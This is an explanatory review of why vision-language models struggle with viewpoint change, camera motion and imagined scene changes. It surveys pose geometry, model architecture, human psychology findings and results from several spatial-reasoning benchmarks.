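# Why vision-language models fail at viewpoint change, camera motion and imagined changes to a scene

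## Viewpoints, camera poses and how a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Claude, GPT and Gemini are VLMs, as are many models with downloadable weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen series. Given a photograph of a living room, a current VLM will usually name the furniture and say correctly that the lamp is to the right of the table. It is less reliable when asked about things the photograph doesn't show directly, such as where the lamp would be for someone sitting across the room, which way the photographer moved between two shots, or what would block the door if someone pushed the table against the wall.

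Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence*, tested the leading models of 2025 on eight spatial benchmarks. GPT-5 matched people at estimating sizes and describing relations within the camera's view, but did much worse than people on questions that required another viewpoint. Similarly, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Space?*, found that most of the VLMs they tested were close to perfect on simple relations in one image but close to chance when they had to relate two images of the same place. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

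Researchers explain the gap in four ways. The model may lose the geometry of the scene while encoding the image, or it may encode the geometry and then fail to use it. It may lack a scene model, meaning an internal record of where things are in 3D that it can update and query from any viewpoint. Or its training data may contain too few spatial examples.

### Poses and frames of reference

A camera pose is a camera's position and orientation in space. It is described by three numbers for position and three for orientation, which are pitch (tilting up or down), yaw (turning left or right) and roll (tipping sideways around the line of sight). In the standard notation, which Deng and colleagues also use, a rotation matrix R represents the orientation and a vector t represents the position. A point with coordinates p′ relative to the camera has world coordinates p = Rp′ + t. The relative pose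 of two cameras is the rotation and translation that carry the first camera's pose into the second's.

Any statement about where something is needs a frame of reference, which consists of an origin and a set of axes. An egocentric frame describes positions relative to an observer ("the lamp is on my right"). An allocentric frame describes them relative to the scene itself ("the lamp is one metre east of the table"), so the description stays true wherever the observer stands. Usage in the literature is inconsistent. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training VLMs to take other viewpoints, uses the label "allo" for questions asked from the position of another person or object in the picture. Strictly speaking, those questions are egocentric, with a different observer at the centre.

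To work out how a scene looks from a new position, one turns the equation for the camera pose around:

p′ = Rᵀ(p − t)

Here p is an object's position in the world, t is the new observer's position, and the columns of R are the observer's axes written in world coordinates. Subtracting t from p gives the object's offset from the observer, and multiplying by the transpose Rᵀ measures that offset along the observer's axes. On a flat floor plan, the result is two numbers, which give how far the object is to the observer's right (negative for left) and how far ahead (negative for behind).

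Suppose a camera stands at (0, 0) and faces north, with a table at (0, 2) and a lamp at (1, 2). The first coordinate runs east and the second runs north.

| Observer | Right and forward directions | Table, p′ | Lamp, p′ | The lamp is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera at (0, 0), facing north | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | right of the table |
| Viewer at (0, 4), facing south | (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | left of the table |
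| Viewer at (−2, 2), facing east | (0, −1) and (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | directly behind the table |

For the viewer facing east, subtracting the viewer's position from the lamp's gives (1, 2) − (−2, 2) = (3, 0). The viewer's right is south, so the lamp is 3 units straight ahead, with no offset to the right or left. The table is 2 units ahead on the same line, so it stands in front of the lamp.

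A model could answer correctly for the viewer facing south without using any geometry, by swapping "left" and "right", but the same swap gives a wrong answer for the viewer facing east. Some benchmarks use this difference. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the MindCube benchmark. One of its settings shows a row of objects from the front and from the side, so that a left-right relation in one view becomes a front-back relation in the other.

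The formula requires each object's position in the world, which a photograph does not give directly. An object's horizontal place in a picture depends on the ratio of its distance to the right to its distance ahead. A lamp at (1, 2) and a lamp twice as large at (2, 4) therefore look the same from the camera, and both appear to the right of the table. But for the viewer facing east, the first lamp is directly behind the table, while the second is 4 units ahead and 2 to the left. A mistake about depth can lead to a wrong answer about another viewpoint, even though it often does no harm when the question is about the camera's own.

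Other cues can settle the depth. If objects stand on a visible floor, the point where each one touches the ground indicates how far away it is. But VLMs may not use such cues. In an example from *CueClash* (Dan, 2026), a pink cube looks too wide to pass between two other objects because it stands nearer to the camera. The cube spans 132 pixels and the gap only 60, but on the ground the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85, so it fits easily. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, answered that the cube would not fit. All three changed their answer when Dan gave them a map of the scene from above.

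### Viewpoint change, camera motion and imagined change

In a question about viewpoint change, the scene stays fixed and the observer moves. Such questions include perspective taking, which means working out what another observer sees or where things lie from that observer's position. Xiao and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which way the observer faces as well as where the observer is, because "left" and "in front" depend on both. To answer for a man in the background of a photograph, a model has to find him, judge from his body which way he faces, and then describe the scene in terms of his left, right, front and back. VLMs often answer from the camera's position instead.

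In questions about camera motion, the model has the reverse task: it receives two pictures and has to infer how the camera moved. If the poses are (R₁, t₁) and (R₂, t₂), the relative rotation is R₁ᵀR₂ and the relative translation is R₁ᵀ(t₂ − t₁). Suppose the camera at (0, 0) in the example moves to (−2, 2) and faces east. It has moved 2 units left and 2 forward and turned 90 degrees to the right, and the table is in the middle of both pictures. The return journey is 2 units right and 2 forward, with a 90-degree turn to the left, so left and right swap but forward does not become backward.

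Deng and colleagues built their main test from real pairs of this type. Both images in a pair have the same object at the centre, and the views are about 15 to 60 degrees apart. Models had to choose between two verbal descriptions of the movement. Traditional computer vision software solves this problem by matching points across the two images and calculating the pose that fits all the matches. A VLM has to work out the movement some other way, and it has to account for objects shifting in the opposite direction to the camera, so that furniture moves left in the image when the camera turns right.

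An imagined change is a movement, rotation or removal that is described to the model without an image of the result. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) breaks a question about such a change into three operations. The model has to recover the original scene from the images, apply the change, and read the answer off the altered scene. Some questions involve moving or removing one object along with whatever rests on it, so sliding a book also moves the cup standing on it. Others involve rotating the whole room around a stationary camera.

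Those last questions make it easy to confuse turning the room with turning the camera. If the room in the lamp example turns 90 degrees clockwise around the camera, the table ends up at (2, 0) and the lamp at (2, −1). The camera's view is then exactly the same as if the camera had turned 90 degrees to the left in the original room. The compass directions differ, though, because turning the room puts the lamp south of the table, while turning the camera leaves it to the east. A model that treats the two as interchangeable will get some questions right and others wrong, depending on which frame the question uses.

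### From pixels to an answer

Qwen3-VL is a fairly typical VLM. It consists of a vision encoder, a small connecting network called a merger, and a large language model (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

The model first divides the image into a grid of small square patches. In the preceding version, each patch is 14 pixels on a side, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a 448 × 448-pixel image yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. The vision encoder turns each patch into a numerical vector. It also passes information between patches, so a vector can reflect its patch's surroundings as well as its contents. The merger then combines each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one vector of the length the language model uses for words, which leaves 256 vectors in this example.

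These 256 vectors, or image tokens, go into the language model's input together with the tokens of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes them as being in the context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model processes the whole sequence and produces its answer one token at a time. Many models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in text.

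Each image token has a marker giving its row and column in the picture, not its position in the scene. The newer Qwen3.5 models keep this arrangement, as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes. No part of the design computes a depth map or a camera pose as a separate step, so whatever the model has learned about the third dimension must be encoded in the vectors.

Training shapes what the vectors encode. Encoders of this family first learn to match images with captions, and a caption such as "a lamp beside a table" is correct from many camera positions. The Qwen Team next trained the merger alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, general visual knowledge and text recognition. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of more varied material. The training also included data on 3D and spatial reasoning, though captions came first.

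Geometry can go missing at several points along this route:

- **In the encoder.** *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports that the geometric signal in Qwen2.5-VL's encoder is strongest in the middle layers and declines towards the output. Qwen3-VL sends vectors from three levels of the encoder into the language model, which may recover some of what the last layer drops.
- **At the merger or after it.** The merger compresses four vectors into one. Experiments in *Grid2Matrix* (2026) recovered the layout of a coloured grid from the vectors just before this step, while the same models' written answers got the layout wrong.
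- **On the way to the answer.** A language model chooses its next word from the vector at the last position in the sequence. Visual information has to reach that position to have any effect, as *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) explains. It can even arrive there and still not determine the word, which is where *Sophon* (2026) locates the failure.

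A model might also preserve every position accurately but never carry out the subtraction and rotation that a new viewpoint requires. Experiments on a model's internals need access to its weights, so their evidence comes mostly from open models, many of them small, and may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### What the tests borrow from psychology

Psychologists studied these abilities in people long before VLMs existed. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, rotated by 0 to 180 degrees. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so participants could not tell them apart by spotting a single odd feature.

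The time people took to recognise a matching pair rose linearly with the angle between them, from about 1 second at 0 degrees to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180, a rate of roughly 60 degrees per second. Turning the object in depth took no longer than turning the drawing in its own plane, although a turn in depth changes the drawing far more. Participants said they had imagined one object rotating until it lined up with the other.

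The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation* entry recounts two objections to that explanation. People may have compared the objects piece by piece, or larger angles may have required more glances back and forth between the drawings. In later experiments, people saw a single rotated letter, with no second picture to glance at, and their response times still rose with the angle.

The participants in 1971 answered 96.8% of the pairs correctly, so the evidence for mental rotation came from their response times. VLM benchmarks mostly reuse these puzzles but measure accuracy instead, so a high score doesn't show whether a model did anything resembling rotation.

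*The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking* (Surtees, Apperly and Samson, 2013) describes two levels of perspective taking. Level 1 is knowing what someone else can see. Three-year-olds can do this. When a card has a cat on one side and a dog on the other, a child looking at the cat can report that the adult opposite sees the dog. Level 2 is knowing how something looks to the other person. When a picture of a turtle lies flat on the table and looks upright to a child of the same age, the child cannot yet report that it looks upside down to the adult.

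Adults also seem to handle the two levels differently. As the angle between their viewpoint and another person's grows, they find it no harder to judge whether that person can see an object, or whether it is in front of or behind that person. They do find it harder to judge whether the object is to the person's left or right, or how a numeral looks to that person. In the 2013 experiments, people did better on these harder judgements when they had turned their own bodies the same way as the figure on the screen, which suggests that they imagined themselves in its place. A VLM benchmark that averages visibility and left-right questions into one score therefore combines two kinds of judgement that people appear to make in different ways.

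*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) applies another classic design, the Director Task, to VLMs. In this task, a participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, some of which are hidden from the director. When the director asks for "the largest block", the right choice is the largest one that both can see. Participants may know what the director can see and still reach for a larger block that the director can't see, so the task separates knowing a perspective from acting on it.

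### Chance levels, human baselines, fine-tuning and probes

Most spatial benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing. The score expected from guessing is called the chance level, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two. Cai and colleagues use a chance-adjusted accuracy to compare benchmarks with different numbers of options. When every question in a benchmark has the same number of options, this equals (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four.

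Chance can be too low a baseline when some answers are correct more often than others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) therefore also reports the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. On one of its yes-or-no tasks, that score is 77%, so a model's score of 75% would be well above chance but no evidence that it can do the task.

A human baseline is the score that people get on the same questions. These baselines often come from small samples. Deng and colleagues asked 25 graduate students to answer 40 examples, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* relies on 30 volunteers who each answered one question per task. With 28 correct answers out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 98%. That is precise enough to show a large gap between people and models, but not to tell whether a model has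 just caught up.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, helps show whether a low score reflects too little training on that task. In the experiments with those 30 volunteers, fine-tuning on 800 examples raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 3.0% to 68.6% at counting the blocks of each colour in a 3D object. The model remained poor at identifying the most common colours from the images, even though correct counts would give the answer. Because gains from fine-tuning can be this narrow, careful studies also test the trained model on other tasks.

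A probe is a small model trained to read some property from another model's frozen internal features. A researcher runs many images through a VLM, records the vectors at one layer, and trains the probe to predict, say, how far away each object is. If the probe succeeds on new images, the information is present at that layer. Researchers often train a second probe on shuffled labels to check that the first has not just memorised its examples. As Dan notes, a successful probe does not show that the VLM uses the information. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the simplest probes only compute weighted sums and miss anything the VLM stores in a more complicated form.

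## What tests of viewpoint change show

### One figure and one object

A model can get a question about another viewpoint wrong because it missed an object, misjudged where things are, or failed to work out the other view. To tell these causes apart, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, asked nine VLMs the same seven questions about each of 144 photographs. Every photograph shows one LEGO minifigure and one object, such as a dog or a chair, on a plain white surface. The photographs vary in which of the figure's four sides the object is on, whether the figure faces towards or away from it, and whether the camera is near the surface or overhead.

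Three questions are about the contents of the scene, such as how many figures there are. Two use compass directions, with north at the top of the picture, and cover the object's direction from the figure and the direction the figure faces. The last two are about the figure's own view, and cover whether it can see the object and whether the object is in front of it, behind it, or to its left or right. Models answered in their own words, but the 128-token limit left little room for a chain of thought.

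| Question | Chance | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the scene (three questions) | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 76.4–99.8% |
| Compass direction of the object | 31.7% (average with the next row) | 98.6% | 95.8% | 79.9–97.2% |
| Compass direction the figure faces | | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.9–55.6% |
| Whether the figure sees the object | 50% | 87.5% | 59.0% | 38.9–56.2% |
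| Where the object is for the figure | about 32% | 59.0% | 39.6% | 20.1–37.5% |

All nine models usually identified where the object was in the picture, but only GPT-4o did much better than chance when asked about the figure's point of view. The paper has no human test score, but the three research assistants who wrote the reference answers agreed on more than 99% of them before any discussion, so the questions are probably easy for people.

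The last two answers follow from the two compass answers. For example, if the object lies west of the figure and the figure faces west, the figure can see it. Góral and colleagues suspected that models failed because they misjudged which way the figure faced. They tested this by stating the correct direction in the prompt, but scores on the visibility question rose only slightly. At least part of the difficulty must therefore come from combining the two directions.

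Some errors look more like a default answer than a mistake in geometry. When the researchers removed the object from 36 of the pictures, GPT-4 Turbo said the figure faced east in 31. It still gave that answer for 27 of 36 pictures with compass letters printed on them, and for all eight photographs of a real person.

Most of these models date from 2024. In *OmniSpatial*, Jia, Qi and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in everyday images, and in models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored above 90% on older spatial tests, including SpatialBot-Bench and EmbSpatial-Bench, which cover topics such as left and right, near and far, and counting. The researchers then wrote harder multiple-choice questions by hand, such as which side the students would be on for someone entering a classroom.

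On the new questions, o3 scored 77.1% when the viewpoint was the camera's, 48.4% when it belonged to someone or something else in the scene, and 48.2% when it was hypothetical. No other model in the main comparison scored higher on any of the three. People scored 98.5%, 94.3% and 90.3%, and random guessing would score about 25%. For hypothetical viewpoints, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.4% with the pictures, while the older GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.4% without them. Common sense about how rooms and streets are arranged may therefore account for many of the models' correct answers.

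### Several pictures of one place

A single photograph may not contain enough information to determine what another viewpoint would show. MindCube, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by supplying several views of each place. It has 21,154 questions on 3,268 images, and most questions are about objects that are not visible in the view the question refers to.

In the rotation setting (1,081 questions), the camera stays in one spot and turns. In an example from *MindCube*, the conference version of the paper (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), someone at the third viewpoint turns 90 degrees to the left, and the model has to say what is then on their left. The answer is whatever was behind them before they turned. In the among setting (18,204 questions), the cameras surround a central object, and each picture shows that object in front of a different neighbour. The around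 setting (1,869 questions) includes the rows of objects described earlier, where left and right in one picture become front and back in another.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 93.3% on "rotation" questions, but only 34.2% on "among" questions (chance is 32.3%) and 41.6% on "around" questions (chance is 30.7%). Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, scoring 85.5%, 26.0% and 38.4%, respectively. This is probably because a model can solve the rotation questions by counting quarter turns, but when the camera also moves to a new position, it has to work out where the objects are relative to one another.

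The small open model DeepSeek-VL2-Small had the highest overall score, 47.6%, with GPT-5 almost level. The overall scores should be read with caution, because the 47.6% the paper reports for GPT-5 does not match its scores in the three settings. The among setting makes up 86% of the benchmark, so those three scores should average about 38% over all questions. GPT-5 may have answered only a smaller subset of 1,050 questions, since its scores average about 47% when weighted by that subset's proportions. Five people who each answered the subset averaged 94.6%.

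In the around setting, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL were about half as accurate on fully hidden objects as on fully visible ones. The models often guessed something nearby instead of finding the hidden object in another picture. They did better with pictures taken from above, which show the gaps between objects.

### Quarter turns and half turns

A 90-degree turn in viewpoint is usually harder for VLMs than a 180-degree turn, which is not what mental rotation in people would suggest.

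*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 VLMs on 2,739 questions in seven groups, which build up from single objects to full changes of viewpoint. The early tasks include recognising the same car from different sides and saying which of two objects is on the left. In others, the model has to identify which way an object moved or turned between two pictures, or how it would look after a given rotation. In the final group, the model sees a tabletop from the front and has to work out how it looks from the left, the right or behind.

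Because the questions have different numbers of options, the researchers report Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers, like the chance-adjusted accuracy described earlier. Negative values are worse than guessing. These are some of the results for the two models with the highest overall accuracy:

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different car among four pictures | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
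| Left or right, from the camera | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Which object is closer, seen from behind | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Which object is on the left or right, seen from the side | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| The same, with the original arrangement stated in words | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Choose the picture taken from a new viewpoint | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

As with the lamp and the table, reversing the original relation works for the view from behind but not for the view from the side, where near and far become left and right. In one question, a meat can is closer to the camera than a pudding box, so someone standing on the left of the scene and looking across it would see the pudding box on the left. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made many errors on questions like this even when the prompt stated which object was closer, so misperceiving the image cannot be the only cause.

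*CVT-Bench* (Vellamcheti, Kothapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one image and tests whether it can work out, without seeing the new view, where one object would be relative to another if the camera moved around the scene by a given angle. The angle varies in steps of 45 degrees. The first version had 5,703 questions about 100 synthetic scenes of simple objects on a flat surface. The current version adds 100 real rooms and 6,130 questions.

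Most questions have two correct relations, such as "front" and "right", so the score is F1, which gives partial credit and penalises both missing and wrong relations. The paper gives no chance level, but a model that guessed one relation on each axis would get half right on average, for an F1 of about 50%.

Across five models and three forms of input, F1 was 16.6 points higher for the original view than for the average of the others on the synthetic scenes, and 15.1 points higher on the real ones. The other views include a full turn of 360 degrees, which changes nothing, so the drop at the difficult angles is larger. The project's *CVT-Bench Results Dashboard* gives scores by angle for the synthetic scenes:

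| Model | Original view | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 89% | 87% | 89% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96% | 77% | 72% | 77% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 63% | 49% | 64% | 84% |

Judging by the overall averages, these figures come from runs in which the models received object positions as text, but Vellamcheti and colleagues found the same dip with images. Kimi K2.5 did no better than guessing at 90 degrees but answered most questions correctly at 180 degrees.

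For quarter turns on synthetic scenes, 74% to 82% of the wrong two-relation answers matched the relations for no turn or a half turn, compared with 4% to 8% for an alternative equally far from the correct answer. The models seem to have kept or reversed the original relations instead of exchanging the two axes.

In *Diagnosing Spatial Consistency across Perspectives and Viewpoints in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found quarter turns harder than half turns, but the typical error was different. Their benchmark, SCOPE, has 20,144 four-option questions about 939 real and synthetic scenes, each with eight views 45 degrees apart. In one task, the model has to imagine moving counter-clockwise around the midpoint between two objects and say where one is relative to the other. The best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 48.5%, against 88.7% for people. At 90 and 270 degrees,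 GPT-5-mini's most common error was to turn by the correct angle in the wrong direction.

The wording may explain some of these errors. Moving the observer counter-clockwise changes the view in the same way as turning the objects clockwise, so a model that turned the objects counter-clockwise would get this wrong answer. But the high human score suggests that people mostly understood the question. The two studies agree that quarter turns are difficult, but not on what the models do instead.

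### Contradictions between views

For a person sitting on a bench, the road is in the same direction no matter where the camera is. In an example from Kim and colleagues, VLMs placed the road in front of the bench, behind it or to one side depending on which photograph they saw. On questions of this type, which take the viewpoint of a person or object in the scene, no model scored higher than GPT-5-mini's 34.9% over the eight views, compared with 83.1% for people.

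Models did far better from the camera's viewpoint than from other viewpoints, with GPT-5-mini scoring 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.9%. Kim and colleagues then converted each answer to a common viewpoint and counted how often all eight answers about a scene agreed. They agreed only about 50% of the time for both models, compared with 87.5% for people. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models rely on shortcuts.

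However, random errors could produce most of that gap. A model that answers 89.6% of questions correctly, with errors spread at random, would get all eight views of a scene right only 0.896⁸ ≈ 42% of the time, and the actual figure is only somewhat higher. The low agreement therefore shows that errors were scattered across many scenes rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones. It doesn't show how the models reached their correct answers.

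Vellamcheti and colleagues used a stricter test of coherence. A model passes on a scene if a single arrangement of objects could make all its answers true, even if those answers are wrong about the scene shown. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 97% of synthetic scenes when it saw one at a time, and on 1% when the prompt contained 20 unrelated scenes with their questions. GPT-5.2's pass rate fell from 63% to 38% when the prompt contained ten scenes.

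Prompt length alone does not explain the fall. For a subset of 15 scenes, the researchers replaced the other 19 scenes in the prompt with irrelevant text of the same length, and Gemini's F1 rose from 69.5% to 88.3%. Its spatial answers were worse mainly when it had to solve other spatial problems at the same time.

*Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find a contradiction between views. Each of its 1,000 questions has four rendered pictures of a room from different positions. Three show the same room. Before rendering the fourth, the researchers swapped, moved, rotated or deleted an object, altered its appearance, or mirrored the whole room. The model has to name the picture that does not fit and explain why.

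The task is difficult because camera movement alone makes every picture differ from the others. In one question, a basketball is missing from two of the four pictures. One picture doesn't show the place where the ball should be, so nothing is wrong, but the other shows that place empty.

Ten people, each answering different questions, got 83.3% right overall. GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 39.7%, or 34.9% counting only answers with a valid explanation. Five other models scored below the 25% expected from guessing: GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (24.2%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (20.6%), Claude Fable 5 (19.3%), Gemini 3.6 Flash (18.7%) and Grok 4.5 (14.3%). Scores also varied with the type of change. GPT-6 Astra Pro found 92.1% of swapped objects, 27.2% of moved objects and 7.2% of rotated objects, while people found 97.0%, 71.6% and 76.0% respectively.

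Scores can fall this far below chance because many questions include an unchanged picture that looks suspicious. In a development set of 100 questions, Cao and colleagues replaced that picture with a clear frontal view of the same room. GPT-6 Astra Pro then found every swapped or deleted object, and its score on moved objects rose from under 30% to over 60%. The frontal view both removed a distraction and added useful evidence, so we can't tell which mattered more. The model could recognise most of the changes when it had a direct comparison, but it often failed to distinguish a change in the room from a change in the camera's position.

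### Overall scores

The benchmarks tested different models, and some human scores come from very few people, so the rows below do not rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

| Benchmark | Images per question | Chance | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Góral and colleagues, object's location for the figure | 1 | about 32% | not tested | GPT-4o, 59.0% |
| OmniSpatial, viewpoint of someone else in the scene | usually 1 | about 25% | 94.3% | o3, 48.4% |
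| MindCube | several | 32.4% | 94.6% (subset) | DeepSeek-VL2-Small, 47.6% |
| SpinBench | 1 or more | 25–50%, by task | 91.2% | GPT-5, 78.5% |
| CVT-Bench, synthetic scenes (F1) | 1 | about 50% | 84.9% (3 scenes) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.2% |
| CVT-Bench, real rooms (F1) | 1 | not given | 81.8% (3 scenes) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.9% |
| SCOPE | 1 or 4 | 25% | 91.2% | GPT-5-mini, 58.6% |
| Same Space or Not | 4 | 25% | 83.3% | GPT-6 Astra Pro, 39.7% |

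CVT-Bench is the exception, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least as high as people on it. Three annotators answered about 180 questions on three scenes from each half of the benchmark, while Gemini's score covers all 100 scenes in each half. Those scores also include questions about the original view, which need no change of viewpoint. Gemini's 94.2% is still a strong result and suggests that the best models no longer have serious trouble with a single image of a few clearly separate objects. *Same Space or Not*, which tested the most recent model of the group, shows how much harder the problem becomes when a model has to reconcile several views of a furnished room.

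### Answering from the given image

Several of these studies found the same error: the model describes the scene as it appears in the picture, although the question specifies another viewpoint. An example from Góral and colleagues shows how this can happen. The picture contains a minifigure and a small black dog. GPT-4 Turbo answered each question separately, without seeing its other answers:

- The dog is west of the figure.
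- The figure faces east.
- The figure appears to face the dog, so it can see it.
- From the figure's perspective, the dog is on its left.

These answers cannot all be true. In (east, north) coordinates, the figure is at (0, 0) and the dog is at (−1, 0). If the figure faces east, its right is (0, −1) and its forward direction is (1, 0), so the dog is at p′ = (0, −1), directly behind it and out of sight. If the figure faces west, as the third answer implies, the dog is at p′ = (0, 1), directly in front. The dog is not to the figure's left in either case; it is on the left only in the photograph, where west is the left-hand side.

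Góral and colleagues report that all nine models often described objects behind the figure as being to its left or right, as one would expect if they were judging position by where things appear in the picture. This pattern is stronger evidence than a single answer, which could be a guess.

Wang and colleagues describe a related mistake by GPT-4o in MindCube. The question was what would be behind someone standing at the third viewpoint. GPT-4o answered that it was a washing machine, on the grounds that one appeared in the background of the third picture. This answer confuses what is behind the object in the picture with what is behind the person looking at it.

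SpinBench has the clearest evidence because it tests two viewpoints on the same pictures. The model gets pictures of a person's face before and after a turn and must identify whether the person turned left or right. One version of the question specifies the viewer's perspective, and the other specifies the person's own. The two answers are opposite when the person faces the camera. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.94 for the viewer's perspective and −0.66 for the person's own, which with two options correspond to about 97% and 17% correct. Guessing at random would score about 50%, so Gemini must usually have given the viewer's answer to both versions.

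Models can also make this error when the positions are stated in words. Some SpinBench questions state that one object is in front and another at the back, then specify a viewpoint from behind. Four small models, including Gemma 3 4B, chose the correct object less than 10% of the time, apparently because they repeated the stated order instead of reversing it. Seven models scored above 95% on the same questions.

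People also confused perspectives in the face task, but they favoured the pictured person's perspective, whereas models favoured the viewer's. People's kappa was 0.61 for questions about the person's own perspective and 0.25 for questions about the viewer's. "Turned left" normally means the person's own left, so people may have kept to that meaning even when the question specified another. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues suggest that models lean towards the viewer because most image descriptions in their training data do, though they did not test this.

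It can be hard to tell from a score alone how often a model makes this error. In SCOPE's questions about the bench, a model that always answered from the camera's position would be right only when the camera faced the same way as the person sitting there. Over eight evenly spaced views, it would score near or below chance, much like a model that guessed.

The error also does not explain all the failures. GPT-5 scored about the same on both versions of the face question, with 78% for the person's own perspective and 81% for the viewer's. Yet its kappa was only 0.38 when it had to work out left and right from the side of a tabletop. GPT-5 could often tell which viewpoint a question called for, but it still made many mistakes in working out what that viewpoint would show.

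## What tests of camera motion show

### How two images reveal the camera's movement

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones, an effect called parallax. When the camera turns on the spot, near and distant objects shift by about the same amount, so parallax can be used to tell the two movements apart.

A point X metres to the right of the camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead appears x = fX/Z pixels to the right of the picture's centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the camera moves t metres to the right, X falls by t and the point shifts left by ft/Z pixels. If the camera instead turns right by a small angle θ (in radians), a point near the centre shifts left by about fθ pixels at any depth. With f = 1000 pixels, the shifts are:

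| Camera movement | Point at 2 m | Point at 4 m | Point at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m to the right | 100 left | 50 left | 20 left |
| Turn of 0.05 radians (about 3°) to the right | 50 left | 50 left | 50 left |
| 0.2 m to the right with a 0.05-radian turn to the left | 50 left | 0 | 30 right |

A point at 4 m shifts by the same amount in the first two rows, so it can't show whether the camera moved or turned, but the points at 2 m and 10 m can. *When Left Is Right?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for video. The two movements look alike when everything is at the same depth but differ when depths vary.

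In the third row, the camera circles an object 4 m away. The object stays in the middle of the picture while nearer things shift left and farther things shift right. To work out this movement, a model has to attribute the foreground's shift mainly to the camera's sideways move and the background's shift to its turn. If it swaps the two causes, it gets both directions wrong.

Two images can show which direction the camera moved, but not how far. Moving the camera 0.4 m past points 4 m and 20 m away would produce the same 100- and 20-pixel shifts as in the first row.

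### How classical software finds the pose

SIFT, a method from 2004, matches points between the two images by finding distinctive spots and comparing their surroundings. LoFTR, from 2021, uses a neural network to match points directly.

Each match limits the possible camera poses. The two lines of sight to the same point meet at that point, so they lie in one plane with the line joining the cameras. If d₁ and d₂ are the directions of the lines of sight, each in its own camera's coordinates, and R and t are the relative rotation and translation, then

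d₁ · (t × Rd₂) = 0

The software combines t and R into a 3 × 3 matrix called the essential matrix and solves for it. The matrix has five unknowns, three for the rotation and two for the direction of t, so five good matches are enough in principle. Because some matches are wrong, a procedure called RANSAC repeatedly draws a small random sample of matches, calculates a solution from it, and keeps the solution that fits the most matches. The software then splits the matrix into a rotation and a direction of movement.

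This works well when the images overlap and contain plenty of texture, but large changes of viewpoint make matching harder. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Relative Camera Pose Estimation via Learned Ranking and Verification*, compared nine pose estimators, including newer networks that predict the pose without explicit matching. In each of four datasets, no estimator was the most accurate on more than 40% of the image pairs.

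### Two movements at once

VRRPI-Bench, the main test by Deng and colleagues, has 1,513 image pairs from 7 Scenes and ScanNet, two collections of indoor video with recorded depth and camera poses. In each pair, the camera partly circles an object, as in the third row of the table above, so the model chooses between "move left while yawing right" and "move right while yawing left". Models can reason in writing before they answer.

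The object is only loosely centred. The researchers accepted a pair of images if the point at the centre of the first appeared within 300 pixels of the centre of the second, and most of the images are 640 pixels wide.

Scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Random guessing gives about 0.50, and always giving the same answer gives about 0.33 if both answers are equally common.

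| | 7 Scenes | ScanNet |
|---|---|---|
| LoFTR with RANSAC | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| SIFT with RANSAC | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
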